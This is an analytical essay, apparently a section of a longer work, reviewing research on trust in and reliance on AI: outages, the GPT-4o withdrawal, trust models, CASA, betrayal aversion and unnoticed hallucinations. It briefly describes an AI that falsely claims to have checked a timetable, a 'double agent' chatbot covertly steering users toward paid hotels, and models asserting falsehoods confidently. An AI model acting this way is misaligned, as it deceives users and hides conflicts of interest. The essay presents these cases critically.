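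People come to rely on AI without choosing to mainly because it is added to products they already use. In *Answer engines and other communication partners* (2026), the sociologist Elena Esposito writes that people communicate *through* a search engine but *with* an answer engine. A search engine offers links, and the user picks one and reads what its author wrote. An answer engine such as ChatGPT composes a single reply. A search page with an AI summary at the top contains both, so a user who types the same words into the same box gets an answer from a model where they used to choose among authors.

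Social media companies have also added AI to familiar products. Snapchat, for example, put a chatbot called My AI in its messaging app. Landerberg, Flatmo and Said (2026), in *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 27 Swedish and Norwegian users aged 18 to 30 three times over four weeks in 2024. Some found the chatbot easier to start using because they already knew the app. Others were warier because they saw Snapchat as a business that profits from data and advertising. So confidence in a host product does not always extend to the AI inside it. But the researchers had asked these people to use My AI and repeatedly asked them about trust, which probably made them more critical than someone who finds a chatbot among their messages.

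The available figures on the reach of AI mostly cover people who use it knowingly, so they understate how many people encounter it. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that ChatGPT reached hundreds of millions of weekly users within three years of its launch in November 2022, and that a 2024 Microsoft survey found that three quarters of knowledge workers use language models at work. Neither number includes people who read an AI summary while looking for something else, many of whom would not think to mention it in a survey.

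AI built into other tools can still leave users a choice, as when they have to press a "summarise" button to get a summary instead of being shown one automatically. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) recommends designing AI as infrastructure so that users stay in control. The paper describes tools that people start deliberately for a defined task and whose output they can inspect, as opposed to one chatbot that takes over the whole problem. This is almost the opposite of what Star and Ruhleder mean by "infrastructure", because a tool that people have to start each time has not sunk into the background.

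### Infrastructure as a level of trust

People's attitudes to infrastructure may also affect how they see whatever runs on it, which researchers call trust transfer. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels at which people form trust: infrastructure, devices and applications. Trust in infrastructure is a general sense that the underlying networks, cloud services and models are dependable. This is close to Luhmann's confidence. Trust transfer would explain why a traveller who has had years of good results from a search engine doesn't question the summary that now appears in it.

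The study did not measure this level separately, however. Between November 2024 and April 2025, the researchers surveyed 1,546 adults in China and the United States to develop a questionnaire, and another 1,426 to validate it. They reduced 72 statements about AI to 22, and the answers fell into four factors:

- **Affective trust**, with statements such as "AI is my close friend".
- **Competence trust**, such as "The AI is reliable".
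- **Benevolence and integrity**, such as being able to confide in AI without it telling others.
- **Perceived risk**, such as "The AI is deceptive".

Sun and colleagues interpret benevolence and integrity as trust in the institutions around AI. This is unconvincing, because the statements are about whether the AI would keep a secret or criticise the respondent in front of other people. Those are things people might wonder about a friend, and the answers give little evidence of whether someone has confidence in a cloud service.

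The researchers then sorted the second group of respondents into six profiles. More than half (53.7 per cent) scored high on all three kinds of trust and low on perceived risk, and Chinese respondents were more likely than Americans to be in this group. Another 24.7 per cent scored moderately on every measure. The "uncertain distrusters" (7.4 per cent) thought AI fairly competent but had little affection for it or belief in its good intentions, while the "rational trusters" (6.0 per cent) thought it competent and safe but felt no warmth towards it. A further 4.6 per cent distrusted AI in every respect. The remaining 3.7 per cent trusted it in every respect but still considered it risky, which is roughly what Luhmann meant by trust.

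The survey cannot establish whether the 53.7 per cent have confidence in Luhmann's sense. They may see little risk because they have weighed it up or because it never occurred to them, and being asked about deception brings the possibility to mind. The researchers also excluded people who said they had never used generative AI, though some of them may have been reading AI summaries for months.

### Relying on what one distrusts

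People can also depend heavily on AI while thinking poorly of it. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight computer science graduate students as they compared pairs of explanations of electrical engineering topics. Each pair had one explanation from a human source and one from an AI, and some explanations were wrong. The students first saw the pairs without source labels, then with labels that were either correct or swapped.

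Students said they trusted teaching assistants more than AI but turned to AI more often. They thought AI tended to make things up and was bad at maths, but it was available at any hour and nobody would think less of them for asking. One student, who called AI terrible at maths, said it was the only option when stuck at two in the morning. Another used it more than they "probably should" because no one was there to judge.

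Pal and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable based on good expectations of the other party. People can rely on a source without such expectations, because reliance also depends on the drawbacks of the alternatives. In terms of Coleman's bet, a student may accept a lower chance of a right answer if asking a person would be embarrassing. Participants in Oh and colleagues' study gave a similar reason. One avoided asking other people for fear of being seen as a "finger prince", Korean slang for someone who bothers others with questions they could easily look up.

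By Luhmann's definition, most of this reliance is trust, because the students had an alternative, knew the AI might let them down and used it anyway. The student at two in the morning is different, because that student had no confidence in the AI and no one else to ask. Luhmann expected people who lack trust to withdraw, but these students mostly stayed away from the teaching assistants, whom they trusted. The study had eight participants, who described their own habits, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. It is still a good reason not to assume that people are using AI less when surveys show a fall in trust.

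### From a choice to a habit

The students still knew they were relying on AI, but with enough repetition people may stop noticing, much as Nguyen's climber stops thinking about the rope. To find out how far this had gone, Oh and colleagues had ten frequent users in South Korea stop using language models for four working days and write a diary entry whenever they felt the urge to use one.

The participants compared going without AI for four days to living without a dishwasher, a car or Google. Searching by keyword, which had once been easy, now felt like hard work. They often underestimated how long a task would take without AI, so they had not realised how much it had been speeding them up. Some put tasks off until the four days were over.

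Other people's expectations also pushed some users toward AI. One graduate student said his professor had told him to use a language model to get paperwork out of the way. Another student had once considered using AI cheating but now believed that people who refused were only hurting themselves. Star and Ruhleder call this learning infrastructure as part of membership. Nobody had forced these students to use AI, but refusing would have put them at a disadvantage among colleagues who used it.

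Going without AI made some of these habits choices again. One student usually had ChatGPT revise her English emails to her professor, but decided during the study that the emails did not have to be perfect. She also concluded that, as a researcher rather than a developer, she did not need to learn to write code entirely without AI. She will presumably keep using AI for code, but because she has now chosen to, her reliance counts as trust in Luhmann's sense.

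A person can give up chatbots and still encounter AI on a search page. For participants who struggled to abstain, the researchers suggested two browser extensions, including one called Bye Bye, Google AI. The study doesn't show how common dependence on AI is, because the researchers selected people for it and the participants knew in advance that they would have to manage without AI.

### Outages

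Outages of AI services are frequent and come without warning. In November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, a company that many websites depend on to stay online, disrupted ChatGPT and other services, and news reports described how much workers had come to rely on ChatGPT. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) presents a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 providers since January 2025. It includes 709 disruptions that lasted between an hour and a day at the 17 providers that develop the underlying models.

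Wu then looked at what happened during outages to people who write automated trading programs for Ethereum, a blockchain that publicly records when new programs are released and when existing ones trade. On the day of an eight-hour outage, about a third fewer accounts than normal released a new trading program. The number was again a third below normal two days later, then rebounded on the third day. This pattern makes sense if an outage interrupts some programmers during final testing and others while they are still writing. Existing programs kept trading as usual.

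The blockchain doesn't record who uses AI or who switched to another provider during an outage, so the dependence on AI is inferred. The inference is fairly strong, because releases of software unrelated to trading did not fall at the same time. These data also avoid the main weakness of diaries and interviews, which is that people have to recognise and admit that they depend on AI.

Experienced people may cope better with losing access to AI. *Beyond Code* (2025) examined a national ban on ChatGPT and found that novice programmers' productivity fell by 15.2 per cent, while more experienced programmers saw no significant change. Another study of a ban followed 36,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub and also found no overall change among experienced developers. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cautions that this ban was short and that some developers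 may have got around it with software that disguises their location.

An outage reveals only part of people's dependence on AI, because they also rely on work it did earlier. If AI wrote the code for a trading program that is already running, the owner relies on that code even when the AI service is down. An office worker who loses ChatGPT for an hour will notice that they use it to draft emails, but not that they still rely on the spreadsheet formulas it wrote.

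### When the model goes and the service stays

Users can also lose a model while the service continues to work. On 6 and 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to its predecessor, GPT-4o. Within hours, thousands of people were protesting, many under the hashtag #Keep4o. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days as a "legacy" option.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts with the hashtag from the nine days after the change. About 13 per cent described dependence on GPT-4o for work or other practical purposes, and 27 per cent described emotional attachment to it. One user had built a creative business around the model and called its removal without notice a huge blow. Others objected mainly to losing the choice: "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional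 Attachment to AI Models* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who similarly pleaded to be allowed to choose the earlier model again.

Lai argues that taking away users' choice turned private grievances into a collective protest about rights. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the grievances. Lai tested it by checking whether posts that complained of lost choice also used the language of rights, but a person who makes one complaint is likely to make the other, whatever set off the protest. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and Lai describes the results as associations, not causes.

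How Luhmann's distinction applies to these users depends on what they had been doing before August. Someone who wrote that they had paid for a choice of models had probably picked GPT-4o on purpose. Others may have used whatever model ChatGPT offered and discovered that they depended on GPT-4o only when it was gone. The posts don't show how many people were in each group. After GPT-4o returned as an option, though, anyone who used it had to select it, so even people in the second group were now choosing it. A later analysis, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), found that users in the movement also discussed notice periods, keeping old versions available and the limits of a company's power to change its models.

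People who use AI inside other companies' products have less chance to object when a model is withdrawn. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), OpenAI ended access to GPT-4o for outside software in February 2026. Customers using such software may have noticed that its answers had changed without knowing that it had lost access to a model.

### A confidence machine?

Blockchain developers tried to give people a firmer basis for reliance than habit. A blockchain is a shared record, for example of Bitcoin payments, that many computers store and check so that no bank has to. Its advocates called it "trustless". De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers (2020), in *Blockchain as a confidence machine*, think this word describes only what the technology removes, and that the technology produces confidence. Anyone who understands Bitcoin's rules can predict how many new coins the network will issue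 and can check every transaction without trusting a bank or the other users.

But people still have to trust those who run and govern the network. De Filippi and colleagues name four groups: powerful businesses such as exchanges and the largest mining pools, which process transactions; the core developers; the currency's users and holders; and regulators. In 2013, an incompatibility between two versions of Bitcoin's software split the network. The largest mining pools resolved this by agreeing to return to the older version. Most Bitcoin owners had no say in the decision, and many had probably never heard of mining pools.

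De Filippi and colleagues use "confidence" to mean assurance that comes from experience or evidence, which differs slightly from Luhmann's sense. The blockchain motto "Don't trust, verify" describes someone who checks, but the average crypto-wallet user has not read any of the code and is closer to Luhmann's confident person.

In *How to Govern the Confidence Machine?*, de Filippi, Mannan and Reijers (2025) extend their earlier argument to online platforms, arguing that confidence in a platform results from trust in the company that operates it. This applies more strongly to AI services. To change a blockchain's rules, developers have to persuade many independent operators to adopt the new version, but OpenAI could replace GPT-4o for most of its users in two days.

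The other half of the comparison fails because an AI service lacks most of the predictability that makes a blockchain a "confidence machine". A language model may give different answers when asked the same question twice, and nobody can work out from its code what time it will give for a train. Users' confidence in it comes mainly from past experience, and once the developer replaces the model, that experience is of the old one. Also, a blockchain only ensures that a payment follows the rules, not that the payment was a good idea, while the traveller needs the AI's answer to be right.

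Some people would like to use AI without depending on a company. In *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This* (2026), a study of people who use decentralised social media, one participant wanted everyone to run AI on their own equipment at home, and another imagined a cooperative whose members pool their computing power. No company can withdraw a model that runs on a user's own computer, so this would have helped the people who lost GPT-4o. The model could still get the train time wrong, though. People also have to choose to install it, so it does little for those who encounter AI only because it appeared in their search results.

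## How do ideas of trust between people carry over to software?

Surveys of trust in AI, such as the one by Sun and colleagues, often ask whether AI is competent, well-meaning and honest. These categories come from research on colleagues and managers, and some fit a language model much better than others.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. The truster expects the other party to do something important, whether or not anyone can monitor or control that party. Their definition concerns parties who seem to act with a will of their own. Like Luhmann, whom they cite, they hold that the truster must recognise a risk.

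Trust also differs from predictability. A boss who always punishes employees for bringing bad news is predictable, and this makes them less willing to speak up.

In this model, three qualities make someone seem trustworthy:

- **Ability** is skill in a particular area. A good analyst may be hopeless with customers.
- **Benevolence** is wanting to do the truster good, apart from any profit motive. It involves some attachment to that person.
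- **Integrity** is keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable. Consistently pursuing profit at any cost doesn't count, unless the truster approves of that.

Mayer and colleagues illustrate these qualities with a junior employee who is deciding how far to trust a mentor. If the employee admits mistakes, a skilled and honest mentor with no particular attachment to the employee may use that information in whatever way helps the company most. A kind mentor who doesn't know what to share with whom could damage the employee's career. A lack of any one quality can therefore undermine trust, though they leave open how low one can be when the others are high.

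Ability is the easiest of the three to apply to a language model, which either can or can't translate a railway notice. But people judge a model's ability by patterns that hold among people. Someone who can explain at length why "halb zehn" means 9:30 will rarely mistranslate it. A model may explain it correctly in one conversation and get it wrong in the next, so a fluent explanation from a model is weaker evidence of ability than one from a person.

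Integrity has a partial counterpart in software. A developer can train a model to follow principles, such as acknowledging uncertainty, and users can see whether it does. Mayer and colleagues also judge integrity by whether a party's actions match its words. A model that reports having checked the timetable when it hasn't fails this test as clearly as a coworker who did the same. However, past conduct is a weaker guide to a model's integrity than to a coworker's, because a developer can replace the model overnight.

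Benevolence is the hardest idea to apply to software. The booking agent makes no money for itself, so it has no profit motive, but it probably has no attachment to the traveller either. The company that sells it does have a profit motive, and its staff may not know the traveller exists.

### Performance, process and purpose

Engineers needed a version of these ideas for machines that people relied on too much or too little. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and it drifted off course for 24 hours without the crew intervening. Some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See reviewed such cases in *Trust in automation* (2004) and defined trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and they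 are vulnerable. Trust in this sense doesn't always lead to reliance, since an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on.

Lee and See base trust in automation on performance, process and purpose, which they match to ability, integrity and benevolence in trust between people. Performance is what the automation does and how reliably it does it. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why the designers built it and whether people are using it as the designers intended.

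With this last substitution, the operator asks whether the designers meant the machine for this job, rather than whether the machine means well, because Lee and See write that automation has no intentions but embodies those of its designers. That question is useful for an autopilot, which has a narrow intended use. But the makers of a general chatbot offer it for everything from poems to tax questions, so knowing their intentions hardly helps a traveller decide whether to ask it about trains.

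Process is difficult to judge too. Users can ask a language model how it arrived at a departure time, but the explanation is more text from the same model and may not describe what happened. Users therefore have to judge it mostly by its performance. According to Lee and See, trust with several bases can be quite stable, while trust with only one is volatile. If so, recent performance should affect people's trust in a chatbot more than their trust in a colleague whose motives they know, at least when they notice the mistakes.

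Trust in machines may also develop in a different order than trust in people. Mayer and colleagues expect people to judge someone's integrity early, partly from what others say, and benevolence only as they get to know the person. Lee and See report an experiment by Muir and Moray in which operators had read a description of what a machine was for. They started with faith in it and judged its dependability and predictability later. Many chatbot users probably also start with faith, because they have heard what the product is supposed to do before seeing it do anything.

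Trust between people also goes in both directions, since each knows that the other is forming an opinion of them. Lee and See describe a test of this by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. Some could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller, and others to what they thought was a human operator but was really the same controller. Those who believed they had a human partner were more likely to delegate if they thought they seemed untrustworthy. With the automatic controller, how people thought others saw them made no difference. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations could weaken this difference between human and automated partners, because users may start to wonder how it sees them.

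### Human-like and system-like beliefs

McKnight, Carter and Clay (2009), in *Trust in Technology*, went further and removed will and motives from the categories. A pilot considering handing over the controls asks whether the co-pilot is willing to fly, but asks only whether the autopilot is able to. McKnight and colleagues therefore replaced the human-like beliefs with system-like ones: functionality (having the features a task needs), reliability (working consistently) and helpfulness (providing adequate help, such as a help menu).

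One reply to the claim that "People trust people, not technology" is that a patient who trusts a brain surgeon relies mainly on the surgeon's skill, since almost every surgeon means well. This is enough to justify asking people whether they believe a technology will work, though it doesn't settle whether software can betray anyone.

| Between people (Mayer and colleagues) | Automation (Lee and See) | System-like beliefs (McKnight and colleagues) | Difficulty with a language model |
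|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance | Functionality | It accepts almost any request, so having the feature says little about the quality of the result |
| Integrity | Process | Reliability | It can invent a train without malfunctioning in any ordinary sense |
| Benevolence | Purpose | Helpfulness | Help is the product itself, not a menu beside it |

The columns match less well than the table suggests. Lee and See count reliability as part of performance, while McKnight and colleagues treat it as the counterpart of integrity. Two studies can therefore use "reliability" for different things.

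*Do People Trust Facebook as a Technology or as a "Person"?* (Lankton and McKnight, 2008) tested whether users hold both human-like and system-like beliefs about Facebook. It analysed answers from 362 students who used Facebook and rated 24 statements about the site, such as that it "does not malfunction for me" or "is honest". A statistical model with six separate beliefs fitted the answers best. Models with a single overall belief, or with only one human-like and one system-like belief, fitted far worse.

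Among the six beliefs, competence and functionality correlated fairly strongly (0.65). Benevolence correlated less with helpfulness (0.41), its supposed counterpart, than with integrity (0.69). Students apparently linked Facebook's honesty with whether it cared about them, and saw both as rather different from whether it had a good help function. Functionality and competence were the beliefs most closely related to whether students intended to keep using the site (0.39 and 0.36).

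The questionnaire grouped its statements under headings such as "I believe MySNW.com is reliable", which encourages similar answers within a group and may have made the six beliefs look more distinct than they were. "Facebook" also named both a website and a company, so respondents may have been rating the company, which can be honest or dishonest in the full sense.

Which set of beliefs matters more seems to depend on the technology. *Technology, Humanness, and Trust* (Lankton, McKnight and Tripp, 2015) compared two technologies that users considered human-like to different degrees. Trust had stronger effects on the measured outcomes when the type of belief matched how human the technology seemed. An earlier version of this work, *Degrees of Humanness in Technology* (Tripp, McKnight and Lankton), ranked Facebook as the most human, followed by a recommendation program and then the database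 program Microsoft Access. It is odd that Facebook ranked above a program that gives advice. Facebook may have seemed human because of the people on it, whereas a chatbot can seem human with nobody else there.

With chatbots, the two kinds of belief may be harder to separate. In *Measuring and Identifying Factors of Individuals' Trust in Large Language Models*, De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,000 people in the United States and divided their trust into "closeness" and "reliance". The two correlated at 0.77, and some statistical checks suggested a single factor. The researchers kept two partly because theories of trust between people distinguish an emotional side from a rational one. Sun and colleagues' larger survey did separate affection for AI from belief in its competence, so it remains unclear how much feeling close to a chatbot leads people to consider it reliable.

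### An AI that contradicts its organisation

Dropping integrity from the questionnaire would miss something that users care about. *When Talk and Walk Diverge* (Ghasemaghaei, 2026) presented 349 employees with a hiring decision and an AI recommendation, to test how they reacted when the recommendation contradicted the organisation's stated policy. A contradiction increased psychological contract breach, the feeling that an organisation has broken an unwritten promise. This feeling in turn lowered participants' trust in the AI's integrity and their reliance on its recommendation. The reaction was stronger when the organisation had expressed its policy in terms of values.

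Participants who found the AI less opaque reacted more strongly to a breach, but their trust in its integrity was also more likely to lead them to rely on it. Making a system easier to understand may therefore increase reliance while the system follows the stated policy and worsen the reaction when it doesn't.

A recommendation can contradict a policy without any technical fault, so users who were asked only whether the AI worked reliably might have reported no problem. It is less clear whose integrity participants were judging, because the organisation, not the AI, had announced the policy. The results fit two explanations. Participants may have held the AI to its organisation's principles, as they would a new colleague, or they may have been annoyed with the organisation and rated the AI lower because the questions were about the AI.

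### Why people are polite to computers

People apply social rules to computers even when they insist that computers don't deserve such treatment. Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves called this "computers are social actors" (CASA), and their best-known evidence is an experiment published in 1994. Heyselaar (2023) describes and repeats that experiment in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*.

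A computer presented Stanford students with 20 facts about American culture, tested them on 12 questions, and then displayed their results and praise for its own teaching. Ten students rated the computer on that same machine and gave it an average of 5.6, while ten who rated it on an identical machine in the next room gave it 4.5. The students behaved as people do when a teacher asks them in person how the lesson went. *Talking body* summarises other experiments in which people thought better of a computer labelled as a teammate, preferred computers that flattered them and applied gender norms to computers.

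Reeves and Nass explained this by evolution. For almost all of human history, only living things, and mostly other people, behaved socially, so people developed quick, automatic reactions to social behaviour. Praise from a computer sets off the same reactions, even in someone who has no false beliefs about the computer. They therefore expected the effect in everyone, however experienced with computers.

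Heyselaar's 132 participants, tested in 2022, gave the tutor an average rating of 5.7 on both computers. Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially only to new technology, and that desktop computers are no longer new. Heyselaar also raises the possibility that today's participants assume all computers are connected, and so were polite on both. The averages are consistent with this, since both are close to the original same-computer group's 5.6, but the comparison is weak evidence because the original participants were Stanford students in the early 1990s and Heyselaar's were Dutch participants three decades later. The original study may also have overestimated the effect, since it had only ten people in each group.

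Researchers disagree about what the replication means for chatbots. Heyselaar thinks that people will stop treating chatbots socially as the technology becomes familiar. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that the effect will apply to language models because they are still new and give richer social cues than a desktop computer. A revised theory, described in *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust*, holds that people gradually learn separate social habits for machines. Someone might thank a chatbot, for example, but feel free to leave in the middle of a conversation. *One size fits all?* offers some evidence that the habits differ, since its participants treated robots less considerately than they treated people.

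The original experimenters had removed nearly everything that might make the computer seem human. It had no voice or picture, called itself "this computer" and never addressed the student by name. Chatbots now say "I", hold conversations in ordinary language and apologise, and many have a name and a voice. Telling users they are dealing with an AI does not remove such cues, according to *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust*, though it may change how users interpret them. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) notes that people judge polite systems more trustworthy even when the politeness has no social function.

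Memory may matter more than any of these cues. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out that the early experiments typically involved a single session with a computer that followed fixed rules. Those experiments are a poor guide to how someone will treat a chatbot that has adapted to them for months.

### Three effects of seeming like an agent

Vanneste and Puranam argue in *Artificial Intelligence, Trust, and Perceptions of Agency* that the human-like features developers often add to increase trust can also reduce it. A name, a gender or a voice can raise an AI's perceived agency, by which they mean how far people see it as able to think, plan and act. Behaviour that users can't predict or explain can also raise it. They describe three ways in which perceived agency affects trust.

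First, people consider an AI with more apparent agency more capable, which makes both the AI and its designer seem more trustworthy.

Second, they pay more attention to the AI and less to the designer. INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?* compares this to a puppet, whose strings become less noticeable the more animated it is. Suppose a passenger rates a rail company's trustworthiness at 90 out of 100 and its chatbot's at 70. If the chatbot counts for a fifth of the overall rating, that rating is 86 (0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 90). If human touches raise the chatbot's share to four fifths, the overall rating falls to 74. For a company that the passenger rates at only 50, the same change raises the overall rating from 54 to 66. A company with a poor reputation therefore has more to gain from a likeable chatbot.

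Third, people expect to be hurt more if an AI that seems like an agent lets them down. They dislike being betrayed, beyond any loss it causes, and this makes them more reluctant to trust.

Coleman's arithmetic shows how these effects can work in opposite directions. When a successful booking was worth £20 and a missed train cost £80, delegating broke even at 80 per cent accuracy. A traveller who thinks a plain booking program is right 82 per cent of the time will therefore use it. If an assistant with a name and a voice made a mistake, the same traveller would also feel betrayed, and would pay £20 to avoid that feeling. This raises the loss to £100 and the break-even accuracy to 100 / (100 + 20), or about 83.3 per cent. If the name and voice raise the traveller's estimate of accuracy to 86 per cent, the traveller will use the assistant. If they raise it only to 83 per cent, the traveller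 will refuse, despite thinking the assistant more accurate than the plain program.

Vanneste and Puranam developed a theory but did not measure these effects, so experiments are still needed to find out how large each one is. They don't assume that more trust is better. Where people rely on AI too much, as researchers have found in some medical uses, designers could change how much agency the AI seems to have.

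### Measuring the fear of betrayal

In *Trust, Risk and Betrayal* (2004), the economists Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser found a way to separate the dislike of betrayal from the dislike of losing money. A participant can take a sure sum or leave the outcome to an anonymous partner, who may share a gain or take advantage. The participant states the lowest chance of meeting a trustworthy partner at which they would take the gamble. If the actual share of trustworthy partners is at least that high, the gamble goes ahead. Otherwise, the participant gets the sure sum. Because the stated threshold doesn't change the odds, participants do best to state it honestly.

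Other participants face the same payments, but a random draw decides the outcome. In one version, the draw also decides what a second, passive person receives, to control for any dislike of ending up with less than someone else. Bohnet and Zeckhauser found that participants demanded better odds from a partner than from a draw, and the difference measures betrayal aversion.

Suppose, using invented payments, that a participant can take a sure £10 or a gamble that pays £16 if it goes well and £6 if it goes badly. The participant could gain £6 or lose £4, so the break-even chance is 4 / (4 + 6), or 40 per cent. Someone indifferent to risk will accept a random draw at those odds. If the same person wants a 50 per cent chance before depending on a partner, betrayal must feel like an extra loss of £2, because (4 + 2) / (4 + 2 + 6) is one half. When 45 per cent of partners are trustworthy, this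 person will refuse to depend on a partner but accept a random draw with the same odds. Refusing gives up 50p on average, since the gamble is worth £10.50.

*Till Tech Do Us Part* (Kormylo, Adjerid and colleagues, 2025) tested whether betrayal aversion extends to algorithms. In an experimental financial market, participants could delegate to a financial adviser that was either a person or an algorithm, with the same risk of betrayal. Betrayal aversion made participants significantly less willing to delegate to the person, and turning down that advice reduced their later earnings by 20 per cent. Kormylo and colleagues found no betrayal aversion towards the algorithm and no resulting loss of earnings.

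This is good evidence that people can face the same odds and the same possible loss and still feel differently about a machine than about a person. It only partly supports Vanneste and Puranam's third effect, because the experiment compared a person with an algorithm rather than a plain algorithm with a talkative one. People may begin to fear betrayal once software has a name and apologises, or they may never fear it as long as they know it is software. To find out, researchers would have to keep the odds and payments the same and change only how human the adviser seems.

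People who feel no betrayal aversion toward an algorithm may still not use it. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people were more likely to neglect an automated aid than a human one, even though they said they preferred the automated one.

### Friends and services

If people don't expect a machine to betray them, they may be less careful than they should be with the company behind it. The security expert Bruce Schneier makes a similar argument about trust in general in *AI and Trust* (2025). He distinguishes interpersonal trust, which people have in a friend's character, from social trust, which is confidence that strangers and organisations will behave predictably. Morals and reputation support interpersonal trust, while laws and security technology support social trust. For example, a friend or the post office may deliver a parcel across town, but only the post office could grow into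 a worldwide service.

People already confuse the two kinds of trust when they think of a company as a friend, which Schneier calls a category error. He expects them to do the same with AI, with worse results, for three reasons. AI systems converse, so people will attribute human traits to them. People will often have to depend on them. And a personal assistant will know more about its user than a search engine or email provider. Companies can exploit this by making the assistant a "double agent" that seems to work for the user but also serves the company. A chatbot might recommend a hotel because the hotel paid the AI company.

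There is some evidence for the confusion. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) studied 24 people who frequently used AI for emotional support, using diaries, interviews and chat transcripts. The AI's personalised, positive and persuasive language seemed to build trust and discourage users from remembering that it was a machine. But participants also trusted it because they had nuanced ideas of how it worked and felt in control of the conversation. All 24 mentioned convenience as a reason for using it, which is how people usually talk about a service, so they don't seem to have simply mistaken it for a friend.

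There is also probably no sharp line between friends and services. Schneier lists reputation among the things that support interpersonal trust, but his example of social trust is an Uber ride, in which driver and passenger compete for star ratings, a kind of reputation. Many people pay a doctor or hairdresser whom they also trust personally. The mentor in Mayer and colleagues' example works for the company and may also be on the employee's side.

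Schneier doesn't need a sharp line, though. A friend who recommends a hotel without mentioning a commission does the same wrong as the chatbot. The harm comes from a hidden conflict of interest, and warmth makes the conflict harder to suspect. This explanation weakens the claim that people's main mistake is putting AI in the wrong category, since a traveller can know that the booking agent is a service and still not know who pays for its recommendations. The explanation fits the laws Schneier proposes, which would require companies to be open about how their AI works and limit how far it can spy on or manipulate users. Such laws would also protect passengers who have no alternative to the rail company's chatbot and so wouldn't be helped by a warning against befriending it.

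## When do users notice an error, and what do they do then?

People can blame someone for an error only after somebody has noticed it and tried to explain it, and many errors probably go unnoticed or unexplained. A traveller who misses a train because the software was wrong finds out about the error, but someone who reads a false date for a battle in an AI summary may go on repeating it for years.

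### How often people check

In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) asked 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models produce. Of the 187 who used such models, 68 per cent said they had come across a hallucination, 18 per cent said they had not and 14 per cent were unsure. Forty-nine per cent said their trust had not changed, while 20 per cent reported a slight loss and 31 per cent a significant one.

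Some of the 18 per cent had probably encountered hallucinations and believed them. The online questionnaire included an example of a hallucination, and a few respondents seem to have lost trust after reading it. One wrote that every answer AI had given them now made them feel insecure. Another had used ChatGPT to summarise a lot of texts and wondered whether to stop.

Most people seem to check little. Ryser and colleagues cite a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66 per cent of employees relied on AI output without verifying it, and an EY survey in which fewer than a third of users checked regularly. In Ryser and colleagues' own survey, 11 per cent said they adjusted their trust to the situation. One respondent trusted ChatGPT completely when a mistake would not matter, but only "70-80%" when the answer had to be right. This is similar to Coleman's arithmetic, in which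 trust requires better odds when the possible loss is larger.

People also need to know something about a subject to see that an answer is wrong. Zhan, Xu and colleagues surveyed 220 people about false or misleading answers from ChatGPT and interviewed another 12. Participants had most often encountered oversimplified and outdated information, which is easy to miss in an unfamiliar field.

Surveys can count only the errors that people noticed and remember. Conversation records partly avoid this limit. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had language models classify 100,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. The models found a failure in 63 per cent of the conversations. In 79 per cent of those failures, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. Another 12 per cent were visible, for example because the user complained,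 and 9 per cent were mixed.

A user who says nothing may still have noticed an error. In the most common pattern, which Potts and Sudhof call "the walkaway", the user abruptly leaves. Some of these users had presumably seen that the answer was useless. In conversations where the user wrote more than once, the share of failures that users gave no sign of noticing fell to half. "The confidence trap", in which the chatbot states something false with complete certainty and the user accepts it, is better evidence of unnoticed error.

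The two researchers also gave 2,000 of the old prompts to newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Failure rates fell from 41.7 per cent to under 10 per cent. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but this was almost inevitable because each exchange ended with the model's answer, so users had no chance to object.

*A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) compared users by how skilfully they worked with AI. The most skilled users had failures in 64 per cent of their conversations, against 24 per cent for the least skilled, partly because they attempted harder tasks. But 59 per cent of the most skilled users' failures were visible, against 12 per cent for the least skilled. Some of this gap comes from the method, because the model that rated users' skill counted refining requests and questioning answers as signs of it, and questioning an answer also makes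 a failure visible. Still, researchers who study blame through complaints in chat logs will collect them mostly from people who work closely with AI rather than from those who accept what it gives them.

Users may also check output less when it looks finished. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with its Claude chatbot from one week. When Claude produced a document, a program or other finished work, users were 14.7 percentage points more likely to spell out their goal, but 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning. Anthropic notes that users may have checked the work outside the conversation, for instance by running the program.

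These figures come from people who chose to use a chatbot. Someone who reads an AI summary above search results has no chat in which to point out an error. People who have confidence in such summaries, in Luhmann's sense, probably check even less than chatbot users do, though this can't be seen in chat logs.

### When an agent does the work badly

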